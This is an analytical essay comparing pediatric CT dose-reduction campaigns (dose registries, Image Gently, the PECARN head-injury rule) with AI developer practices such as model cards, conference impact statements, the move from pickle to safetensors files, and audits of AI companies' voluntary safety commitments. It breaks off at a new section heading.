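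Some AI companies may not welcome surveys of their employees. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Researchers also lack a list to sample from, because nobody licenses AI developers the way Washington State designates trauma centers. As a result, they often can't say how many people they failed to reach.

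Better wording would help even with an imperfect sample. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) surveyed people who build products on top of existing AI models. It used concrete failures in place of the vague term "AI safety" and asked what developers would do next, but the answers still measure intentions. A survey could instead ask developers about the last model they worked on, including whether its safety tests finished before release and whether anyone on the team had wanted a delay.

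## Dose registries and scan counts: what changed for children and where uptake stalled

The radiation children receive from CT depends on the dose of each scan and the number of scans. Image Gently asked hospitals to reduce both. Radiology staff control the dose, but the doctor treating the child decides whether to order a scan.

### Radiation per scan

Surveys depend on hospital staff to look up their settings and report them accurately. A dose registry removes that step because hospitals send the dose recorded for each scan to a shared database. The American College of Radiology opened a national one, the Dose Index Registry, in 2011. Each participating hospital gets a quarterly report comparing its doses with those of the other participants.

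Sadigh, Kadom and colleagues (2018), in *Noncontrast Head CT in Children*, analyzed 295,296 head scans that hospitals had sent to the registry between July 2011 and June 2016. The scanner dose index for a child's head always refers to the small cylinder, so the confusion over displays that plagues body scans does not arise. The median was 33 mGy, but it varied with the type of hospital:

| Type of hospital | Median scanner dose index | Range of the middle half of scans |
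|---|---|---|
| Children's | 26 mGy | 19–33 mGy |
| Academic | 32 mGy | – |
| Community | 40 mGy | 27–52 mGy |

The median dose at community hospitals, where most Americans go, was 54 percent higher than at children's hospitals. It was also higher in suburban and rural areas (41 mGy) than in metropolitan areas (30 mGy).

Part of this gap is harmless, because older children have larger heads and need more radiation, and general hospitals scan more teenagers. The difference between types of hospital remained when Sadigh and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but it was too small to matter clinically among children aged six and under, who accounted for about a third of the scans. Perhaps technologists rarely forget to change the settings for a toddler but are more inclined to use adult settings for a 12-year-old. Children's hospitals may also do more quick, low-dose scans to check shunts,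 the tubes that drain fluid from the brain, which would lower their median dose.

Other features of the registry make the national picture look better than it is. Participation is voluntary, so the hospitals that send data are probably more careful than the rest. Wildman-Tobriner, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Using the American College of Radiology Dose Index Registry*, also found that as many as 32.4 percent of the children's examinations listed as single scans included more than one exposure. Counting the extra exposures raised the dose index.

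Data from another registry, at the University of California, San Francisco, are less reassuring about infants. In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025) estimated that a routine head scan gave the brain of a boy under one year old 60 mGy on average, compared with 48 mGy for boys aged five to nine. These figures are not directly comparable with the medians above, because they are doses absorbed by the brain and because a few very high doses can raise an average. But infants would probably not get the highest doses if hospitals had fully adjusted for size.

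#### Comparing children of the same size

Keith Strauss, the physicist who had asked manufacturers for a size-specific dose display in 2008, led a study that avoided the problem of age by grouping patients according to the width of the body part scanned. *Radiation Dose for Pediatric CT* (2019) covers 239,622 scans from 2016 and 2017. They came from 519 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *Academic pediatric facilities have lower CT radiation dose*, which gives these examples:

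| Scan and width of body part | Academic pediatric | Nonacademic pediatric | Academic adult | Nonacademic adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, 18–22 cm (size-specific dose, mGy) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Abdomen and pelvis, 14.5–18 cm (size-specific dose, mGy) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Brain, 14–15.5 cm (scanner dose index, mGy) | 23.3 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 39.1 |

Academic pediatric facilities gave the lowest doses, sometimes half as much as other facilities gave a child of the same size. This is much better evidence of avoidable radiation than the raw medians, because size can't explain the difference. It affects many children, since 65 percent of the scans took place at nonacademic adult facilities, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors.

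Facilities that mostly treat adults also adjusted doses for size. The nonacademic ones gave their smallest patients 51 percent of their adult dose on average, according to M3 India's *Radiation dose for pediatric CT* (2019). This is a real reduction because the figure is a size-specific dose, and adult settings would have given a small child more than the adult dose. By 2016, adjusting doses for children had spread well beyond the specialists, at least among hospitals willing to share their data, and the remaining disagreement was over how much to reduce them.

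#### Whether doses fell

Strauss told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that doses in children's CT had fallen significantly, and credited both better scanners and the Image Gently campaign (RSNA's *Academic Pediatric Imaging Facilities Deliver the Lowest Radiation Dose*). Doses probably did fall, but the registry opened three years after the campaign's launch and has no earlier doses for comparison, so it can't show how much the campaign contributed.

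The newer figures don't fill this gap. *U.S. Diagnostic Reference Levels and Achievable Doses for 10 Pediatric CT Examinations* (Kanal, Butler and colleagues, 2022) used 1,543,535 scans from 2016 to 2020 to set dose targets for hospitals. The median dose for a head scan ranged from 19 mGy in the youngest children to 46 mGy in the oldest. Sadigh and colleagues reported one median for all ages, so comparing the two sets of figures cannot show a trend. The best evidence of a decline starting near the campaign's launch is still the Washington State survey, in which only 17 hospitals gave a usable dose the first time.

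### How many children get scans

Children's CT scanning grew rapidly before the campaign. The number of US emergency department visits in which a child had a CT scan rose from 0.33 million in 1995 to 1.65 million in 2008.

The growth then reversed at children's hospitals. Jennifer Marin and colleagues examined 26 million emergency visits to 32 of these hospitals, Physician's Weekly reported. The share of visits with a CT scan fell from 3.9 percent in 2009 to 2.9 percent in 2018. That meant 27,487 fewer visits with a scan in 2018 than at the 2009 rate, which an editorial published with the study estimated might have prevented 25 to 50 cancers. But the whole decline came by 2014, and the rate stayed at 2.9 percent through 2018.

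National figures for head injuries, the most common reason to scan a child's head, show no such decline. Brett Burstein and colleagues used a government survey designed to represent all US emergency departments (*Use of CT for Head Trauma*) and found that 32 percent of children with a head injury had a CT scan from 2007 to 2015, with no significant trend.

That survey included only 3,054 children with head injuries, so it could have missed a modest change. Its confidence interval includes a fall of 3 percent a year in the odds of a scan, which would have taken the rate from about 33 percent in 2007 to 28 percent in 2015. But the survey does make a fall as steep as the one at children's hospitals unlikely. The results probably differ mainly because of where children go. MDedge reported that about 88 percent of the children in the survey went to a nonteaching or nonpediatric hospital, so big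 changes at children's hospitals would barely affect the total.

Scans for abdominal pain, which doctors often order to look for appendicitis, stopped increasing. Yee, in *Kids get fewer CTs, but adults' rates continue to rise*, gives national figures for emergency visits with this complaint:

| Share of visits for abdominal pain | 1997–98 | 2009–10 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who had CT | 1.2% | 16.6% | 14.7% |
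| Children who had ultrasound | 4.3% | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| Adults who had CT | 3.9% | 35.6% | 37.8% |

A separate analysis of the same government survey, described in Children's National Hospital's *General emergency departments use CT to diagnose abdominal pain in children*, also found that children's CT use had been flat since 2011.

A plateau in children's scans can count as success if scanning would otherwise have kept growing, and the adult figures suggest it would have. The contrast is similar for head scans. The share of US emergency visits, at all ages, that included a head CT rose from 6.7 percent in 2007 to 10.3 percent in 2022 (HealthDay, 2025). Something held children's scanning back while adults' scanning grew. However, adults are an imperfect comparison because Image Wisely was urging restraint for them too and doctors have fewer alternatives to CT for older patients.

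Evidence from Canada makes it harder to credit Image Gently with all of the decline in children's CT scans. In Ontario, the rate began to fall in 2006, two years before the campaign launched, and kept falling by about 5 percent a year until at least 2016. In a group of US health care systems, the rate stopped growing around the same time but didn't fall steeply until 2009 to 2013. Doctors had been reading about the radiation risk to children since 2001, so some of them may have ordered fewer scans even without the campaign.

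It is uncertain whether US hospitals now do fewer CT scans of children in total. Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated about 3.07 million in 2023, compared with an estimate of 4 million for 2006. They assumed that children had 3.3 percent of all CT scans, the share in the American College of Radiology's data. A market survey puts the share at 9 percent, which would mean about 8.4 million scans in 2023.

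### The PECARN rule for head injuries

Much of the fall at children's hospitals may have come from research on when a scan is necessary. In 2009 the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) published a rule for deciding which children with a head injury need a CT scan, based on a study of more than 42,000 patients. *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation* (Atabaki, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer than 10 percent of scans for mild head injuries show any injury inside the skull, so there was plenty of room to reduce scanning.

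The doctor uses one checklist for children under two and another for older children, and each sorts patients into three levels of risk:

- A child who is confused or unusually drowsy, or who shows signs of a skull fracture, is at high risk and should have a scan.
- A child with a lesser warning sign is at intermediate risk, and the doctor can either order a scan or watch the child for a few hours. In an older child the sign might be vomiting or a severe headache, and in a baby it might be a swelling on the side or back of the head.
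- A child with none of these signs is at low risk and can go home without a scan. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 such children turn out to have a clinically important brain injury.

At a hospital in Beirut that adopted the PECARN rule for minor head trauma, 80 percent of 1,362 children were at low risk (*Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma*). *Computed Tomography Utilization in the Management of Children with Mild Head Trauma* (Leva, Do and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that proper use of the rule could safely avoid up to 25 percent of emergency head scans. A 25 percent reduction would lower the national scan rate from 32 percent of head injuries to 24 percent.

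Scan rates changed little in the first six years. AuntMinnie's *High rate of pediatric head CT persists despite efforts* reported that doctors scanned 33.2 percent of children with head injuries in 2007–09 and 31.4 percent in 2010–15, a difference small enough to be chance. The rule did not spread far through publication alone, even though it was free, saved money and had a large study behind it.

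The rule is a better explanation for the fall at children's hospitals. It appeared in the year the decline began, and its researchers worked in pediatric emergency departments. Most of the decline in CT also came from a few diagnoses, led by concussion, appendectomy, shunt procedures and headaches, according to AuntMinnie. A general worry about radiation should have reduced scans for many complaints. The pattern suggests that doctors cut back mostly where they had been given a rule or another imaging method.

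### Ultrasound and MRI as substitutes

Neither ultrasound nor MRI exposes a child to X-rays. At the 32 children's hospitals, the share of emergency visits with an ultrasound rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percent between 2009 and 2018, and the share with an MRI rose from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Doctors increasingly used ultrasound to look for appendicitis and MRI to check shunts, two of the areas where CT use fell most.

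The campaign may still have contributed to the switch to ultrasound. Ultrasound is often less precise, so a doctor needs a reason to choose it, and concern about radiation is an obvious one. But the campaign could not have had the same effect if hospitals had been unable to provide a substitute, and a general hospital may have nobody on duty at night who is practiced at finding a child's appendix with ultrasound.

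Most of the new ultrasounds also did not replace CT scans. In 2018 the hospitals recorded 92,582 more visits with an ultrasound than they would have at the 2009 rate, more than three times the reduction in visits with CT. Marin and colleagues thought some of these ultrasounds were probably unnecessary. The editorial warned that extra imaging can also do harm by revealing harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests and treatment.

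### What a cut at children's hospitals is worth nationally

The fall from 3.9 to 2.9 percent of visits is a cut of about 26 percent. Before the campaign, general hospitals did 90 percent of children's emergency CT scans and children's hospitals did the other 10 percent. If that split still holds, a 26 percent cut at children's hospitals alone lowers the national total by about 2.6 percent. General hospitals could save as many scans by cutting theirs by about 2.9 percent.

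The answer depends on the 90 percent figure, which is old. By 2008 the general hospitals' share had fallen to about 87 percent, which would raise the national effect to a little over 3 percent. *Imaging Utilization Among Pediatric Beneficiaries at Children's Hospital Versus Non-Children's Hospital* (Pelzl, Doria and Drake, 2026) uses more recent data on a different group of patients. It covers 5.5 million outpatient and emergency claims from 2019 under Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Children's hospitals had 53 percent of the visits and used CT in 0.5 percent of them, while other hospitals used it in 1.0 percent of theirs. At those rates, children's hospitals did a little over a third of the scans, and a 26 percent cut there would lower the total by about 9 percent. But 85 percent of these visits were not emergencies, so the lower estimates are better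 for emergency scans.

General hospitals matter even more when the dose per scan is included. If children's hospitals do 10 of every 100 head scans at 26 mGy each, and general hospitals do the other 90 at 40 mGy each, the doses add up to 3,860 mGy. If the children's hospitals did 26 percent fewer scans, the total would fall by 68 mGy, or less than 2 percent. If the general hospitals did as many scans as before but matched the children's hospitals' dose, it would fall by 1,260 mGy, or 33 percent. This exaggerates what is possible, because general hospitals see older children who need more radiation. But even if they could close only a quarter of the gap, they would reduce the total by over four times as much as the children's hospitals would by scanning less.

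### Why general hospitals lag behind

The gap in scanning between general and pediatric hospitals existed before the campaign. Between 1995 and 2003, general emergency departments scanned 22 percent of children with head injuries, while pediatric departments scanned 13 percent (*Pediatric Head Trauma* (2007)). In Burstein and colleagues' later data, the odds of a scan were still 53 percent higher at nonpediatric hospitals after adjustment for age, urgency and other factors. Four explanations are common, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

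#### Few child patients

Staff who rarely scan children get little practice and have less reason to spend time on their protocols. Sadigh and colleagues found higher doses at facilities that averaged 100 or fewer examinations a month.

A hospital with few child patients also has trouble judging its own performance. Siddique, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging longitudinal ACR CT Dose Index Registry data to improve interpretation*, tried to track doses at the University of Kentucky from 2020 to 2025. Of the 50 combinations of 10 common children's examinations and five age groups, only 11 had at least 30 scans in three or more quarters. A small rural hospital would have far fewer scans, so the results in its quarterly registry report could swing by chance and staff could learn almost nothing from them.

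But treating many children does not by itself make a hospital careful. Nonacademic pediatric facilities treat mostly children, and in Strauss's data their chest doses were nearly as high as those at nonacademic adult facilities. Leva and colleagues found something similar for the decision to scan in records from 69 New Jersey hospitals. In 2014–15, general hospitals with at least 10,000 child emergency visits a year scanned 34.2 percent of children with mild head injuries, and those with 1,800 to 4,999 visits scanned 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children's hospitals scanned only 19.2 percent of children with such injuries.

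#### Older equipment

Sadigh and colleagues suggested that small rural hospitals may have poorer scanners that need more radiation to produce an acceptable image. This is plausible, but they had no data on the age of the scanners. Poor equipment is less likely to explain the doses at academic adult hospitals, which usually have modern scanners. Their dose for a child's brain scan was still 59 percent higher than at academic pediatric facilities. Old scanners also can't explain why doctors at general hospitals order more scans.

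#### No specialist staff

Specialists seem to matter for both the dose and the number of scans. RSNA attributes the low doses at academic pediatric centers partly to their larger teams, which have enough people to review protocols and care for each child during a scan. In a comparison reported by Diagnostic Imaging, effective doses in all but one weight group were significantly lower at a dedicated pediatric radiology department (244 patients) than at a department that handled both adults and children (495 patients).

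*Emergency department practice variation in computed tomography use for children* (2014) compared the scanning decisions of doctors with different training. For children over two with a minor head injury, the odds of a scan were 68 percent higher with a general emergency doctor than with one trained in pediatric emergency medicine. If the pediatric specialist scanned 25 percent of such children, the general doctor would scan about 36 percent. For children under two, the odds were 24 percent higher. Injury severity did not explain the variation. But doctors of every background scanned too many low-risk children, so hiring more specialists would not have solved the whole problem.

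#### Weak ties to the professional societies

Doses are low at urban academic centers and high in rural areas, which fits Rogers's prediction that poorly connected hospitals will change last. Poor connections would also help explain why nonacademic pediatric facilities do worse than academic ones, since university staff are more likely to attend conferences and write the guidelines.

None of these studies recorded which hospitals had links to pediatric radiologists, however, and such links come largely through the specialists themselves. A hospital with a pediatric radiologist gains both the specialist's skill and a connection to the society, so its low doses can't show which of the two helped. The best way to separate the two effects is to bring the practice to general hospitals without changing their staff. New Jersey's hospital association did this with the PECARN rule in 2016, and the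 gap with children's hospitals narrowed afterward.

Membership in the network does not guarantee effort either. At the time of Strauss's study, only 29 of the 250 pediatric hospitals on the Children's Hospital Association's list were sending data to the dose registry. By joining, the best-connected hospitals could easily have shown the others what was possible.

A lack of specialist staff is the best-supported explanation, because it fits both the higher doses and the larger number of scans, and because researchers have compared the doctors directly. Weak ties probably contribute. Having few child patients makes the problem harder to notice, and old equipment may account for some of the high rural doses.

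### Why children's hospitals stopped improving

None of these explanations applies to the children's hospitals, which have the patients, the specialists and the connections. Yet their CT rate stopped falling in 2014. House, Marin and Coon (2024), in *Trends in Low-Value Care Among Children's Hospitals*, used hospital records to track tests and treatments that usually do patients no good. Among those provided in the emergency department, CT scans for minor head injury increased the most, from 17 percent of eligible visits in 2016 to 23 percent in 2022.

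The children's hospitals may have already made the easy substitutions by 2014, once ultrasound had become routine for appendicitis. That would explain a plateau but not a rise. The pandemic could explain some of the rise, if parents kept children with very mild injuries at home and the remaining patients were sicker.

Fading interest in radiation is another possible explanation, but the problem was wider than CT. Of the 21 emergency services that House and colleagues tracked, 11 became more common and only one became less common. Busy departments may have been ordering more tests of every kind. If so, a campaign about radiation would have had to work against that pressure every year just to keep its gains.

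## Measured practice among AI developers: documentation, safer defaults and kept promises

AI developers have no equivalent of the dose registry. The closest thing is Hugging Face, a site where many of them share models and anyone can see which files they have uploaded and when. Researchers can therefore count, without asking the developers, how many models come with a model card or in a safe file format. But the record covers only openly shared models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the files of their most capable models, so outsiders have to judge those companies mainly by what they publish.

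### Model cards and their empty sections

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, proposed the model card, partly to show how well a model worked for different groups of people. No law required one. Hugging Face later gave every model a page that displays its card, and published a template with headings such as training, uses, limitations and environmental impact.

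Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for each standard section:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
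| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers who wrote a card described how they had trained the model, but fewer than one in five described its limitations. Of all models, including those without a card, only about 7 percent had a limitations section. The search relied on keywords, so it probably missed some limitations that developers described in unusual words.

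The training section of a model card is much easier to write than the limitations section. The developer already has the settings in the code, and Hugging Face's training software can copy them into a draft card. A limitations section takes testing and thought, and it gives people reasons not to use the model. Hugging Face's user research found that developers had the most trouble with the sections on limitations and uses. Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with a limitations or evaluation section were falling.

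Cards have since become more common. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) describes a download of all 1,576,166 cards on the site, nearly 50 times as many as in 2022. Hugging Face probably had at most about 2.7 million models at the time, so more than half would have had a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that all but two of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had one. But only 75.2 percent had fields specifically about safety, and developers often buried safety information in a general description.

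Less popular models are less well documented. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to extract information from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found a license for 73 percent of them, the training data for 39 percent, limitations for 17 percent and an assessment of safety risks for 10 percent. The tool found nothing in some categories, which suggests that it overlooks things, so the true shares may be higher. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, but the two studies used different methods on different sets of models, so this doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

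Even a completed section of a model card may not be very useful. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards and found that over 90 percent covered technical basics such as the model's design and test scores. Many mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but few covered these in any depth.

Developers have a selfish reason to write a good model card if it attracts users. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most downloaded 10 percent of models had cards with a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80 percent. This may be because well-funded teams produce both better models and longer cards. An experiment in which researchers added cards to existing models is better evidence of cause. The popular models' cards stood out for their length, code examples and links to research papers, which help people use a model but don't require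 the developer to disclose its weaknesses.

### What a conference can require

Researchers can also enforce a norm on one another without a law, because they need conferences to accept their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including possible harms.

Authors complied, at least formally. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects all 1,898 statements from that year's papers. It was less clear what the statements should contain. The official guidance was brief and allowed for theoretical work with no foreseeable effect on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that authors were confused about how anyone would assess the statements and wanted examples.

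That paper also analyzed a sample of 300 statements. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment and other subjects, and some recommended ways to prevent harm, but some were more specific than others. Neither study could show whether the requirement changed anyone's research. The requirement probably had little effect on the papers, since most authors would have finished the work before writing the statement.

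NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors use it to report, among other things, whether they have described the limitations of their work and discussed its potential negative effects on society. A checklist takes less time and reminds people of things they might forget. But authors can truthfully answer yes if their paper has one vague sentence about misuse, just as a hospital can truthfully say it has a pediatric protocol even if the protocol is poor.

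Conference rules seem to do more when anyone can check the result. Readers can immediately see whether a paper's code is available, which is not true of careful thought about social harm. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on whether other researchers could reproduce the work, and encouraged authors to publish their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who organized the effort, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. Publishing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

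### A file format that cannot run hidden code

A trained model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which developers save in files and share. For years, many developers used pickle, a general-purpose file format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the computer runs them when someone opens the file. An attacker can add instructions to steal passwords or delete everything on the machine.

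Hugging Face released a safer file format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so it contains no code to run. Hugging Face and two other AI organizations then commissioned an outside security audit, and all three decided, based on the results, to move toward making safetensors their default (EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). The change came from a supplier, as when a scanner manufacturer installs new settings, more than from a professional campaign.

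#### Converting old models

Hugging Face also built a tool that makes a safetensors copy of an existing model and proposes it to the model's owner, who only has to check and accept it. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) tracked 43,596 of these proposals in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. By August 2024 owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent unanswered.

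Anyone can ask the tool to convert anyone's model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't requested for models they no longer maintained. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Some owners had good reasons for caution. A few found that the new file crashed or the model performed worse, and in February 2024 security researchers showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion tool.

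Casey and colleagues also examined 1,032 older repositories (collections of model files) whose owners had changed something in 2024. About 400 of them, or 39 percent, had accepted a safetensors copy. This figure overstates how willing owners in general were to accept one, because accepting a copy in 2024 could itself bring a repository into the sample. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7 percent also kept the old file, which lets people with older software keep using the model but leaves the riskier format available.

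Some developers were drawn to safetensors for reasons other than security. One wrote that the main attraction was much faster loading. Like the benefit of lowering a scanner setting, this doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and it doesn't matter much if the designers had a different benefit in mind.

#### New models and the changed default

In November 2023 Hugging Face made safetensors the default format for saving models in its most widely used software library. Until then, nearly all the safetensors files that Casey and colleagues found in older repositories had come from the conversion tool. Most of the files that developers added without the tool date from after that month.

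*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file, and 21 percent offered the model only as pickle. The share is much lower among recent models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with over 1,000 monthly downloads, and only 9.3 percent contained pickle files.

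These figures are consistent with the new default changing what developers do with new models while leaving most old models as they were. They do not show a fall from 44.9 to 9.3 percent, because the earlier count included old models and the later one excluded them.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives a conflicting estimate, that only 6.6 percent of models have adopted safetensors. It may cover all models on the site, most of which hardly anyone downloads, or it may count adoption differently. The other evidence is stronger for the models people actually use. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading open models now come out in safetensors by default and that the main programs for running them support it. In April 2026, Hugging Face handed the format over to the PyTorch Foundation, which also oversees PyTorch, the most popular software for building models (Hugging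 Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

PyTorch's developers also changed a default, this one for people opening model files. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default blocks any pickle instruction that is not on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent contained a model this rule would block. A safe default that stops people from working gives them a reason to turn it off. The makers of flair, a library for analyzing text, did so to keep their users' models loading.

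Nobody appears to have measured whether the new safetensors format has reduced the number of successful attacks. One study that Kellas and colleagues cite found that the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. Almost all malicious models on the site use pickle, so a person who opens only safetensors files avoids most of the danger.

### Do built-in practices spread further?

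The counts from Hugging Face suggest that they do:

| Practice | What the developer has to do | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share a popular new model without pickle files | Often nothing, because the software already saves in a safe format | 90.7% of repositories |
| Accept a safetensors copy of an existing model | Check the copy and approve it | 13.9% of proposals |
| Remove the old file after converting | Delete it | 1.3% of converted repositories |
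| Describe a model's limitations | Test the model and write a section | 17.4% of cards in 2022 |

The comparison is not entirely fair. Developers pay attention to a model when they release it and may have forgotten it two years later, so new models would probably have done better even without a default. Writing about a model's limitations is also harder than changing its file format.

Environmental impact is a better test, because developers could report it themselves or have a tool do it. In 2022, 639 of 32,111 cards had a section on it. In 542 of these, the wording came straight from two automated tools for building models, which estimate carbon emissions and add them to the card. Developers seem to have written the section on only the other 97 cards, or 0.3 percent of the total. The tools therefore increased the number of cards with this information more than sixfold, but they still reached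 fewer than 2 percent of cards because few developers built their models with them. A built-in practice reaches only the tool's users, which is why a change to a library that nearly everyone uses matters so much.

The safetensors default also went further than the scanner manufacturers' 2013 standard, which left technologists to select the children's settings themselves. With safetensors as the default, developers now avoid pickle's dangers even if they have never heard of them.

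Software can take over only the parts of a practice that need no judgment, such as saving a file safely or recording how long training took. An AI model could now draft a decent limitations section from a set of test results, but somebody still has to decide which tests to run and whether the results are bad enough to delay a release, and those decisions matter most for safety.

### Company promises as a comparison

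Promises by AI companies are a useful comparison for professional campaigns because outside researchers have checked those promises more systematically than anything AI developers have promised one another.

#### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the answers separately and initially agreed on only 76 percent, which shows how vague some of the promises were.

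The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share information with the government that met the researchers' standard.

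The 16 companies scored worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. They did best on labeling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no models that generate images or sound and mostly passed by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

#### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about their main model, including the data and computing power behind it, its risks and who uses it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each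 scored 14.

Changes in the method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new, on 16.6 of the 100 items on average. This suggests that a direct request from someone who will publish the answer can lead companies to disclose more. In 2025 the researchers added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they also made several questions harder.

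But companies did become more secretive in some respects. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, revealed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Under the same new questions, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one. If so, a public ranking can push the worst performers to improve but has little effect on a company that is already no worse than its main rivals.

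#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Its staff collect evidence on 37 topics, and seven outside experts give the companies grades from A to F in six areas. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each topic.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
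| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's improved. The institute had added two topics, serious incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

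The clearest evidence of broken promises comes from pledges to pause development, and it doesn't depend on the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. By the summer of 2026, all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

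Every signer of the White House commitments reported its models' abilities, which helps sell the models, but the companies dropped the promise to pause even if others did not before it had been seriously tested. This pattern fits collective action theory. A conditional pledge may be more honest than an unconditional one that nobody would keep, but the companies have not agreed on what would trigger a joint pause or who would decide.

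### What public records miss

All three audits depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A zero on the White House scorecard can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose its work. This ambiguity matters most for the low scores on theft, because a company that describes its defenses in detail may help a thief. Scores can also be too high. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, including xAI, which had answered every earlier one.

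The audits also don't show whether a promise changed what a company did. The early signers of the White House commitments scored higher than the later ones, but they may already have been doing more before they signed. To find out, researchers would need scores from before 2023, just as they would need children's CT doses from before Image Gently to judge that campaign's effect.

Public records also contain little information about the developers themselves. A model card or safety report gives the results of the tests a team ran but leaves out the ones it skipped because the release date was too close. If an engineer asked for another week and a manager refused, no public record shows it. Companies presumably know when each safety test finished and when the model came out, and the outside evaluators now at Anthropic could compare those dates and publish the result if the company allows it.

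## Trials and before-and-after studies: which parts of a campaign change behavior

Dose records and scorecards show what hospitals and companies did, but seldom why. A randomized trial is the best way to find out, because chance decides who gets help, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Nobody could have run a trial of Image Gently as a whole, since it addressed the entire profession at once. Researchers have instead tested some of the things a campaign can do, such as telling a hospital how its doses compare with others' or advising it on settings.

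### Feedback and advice at 100 facilities

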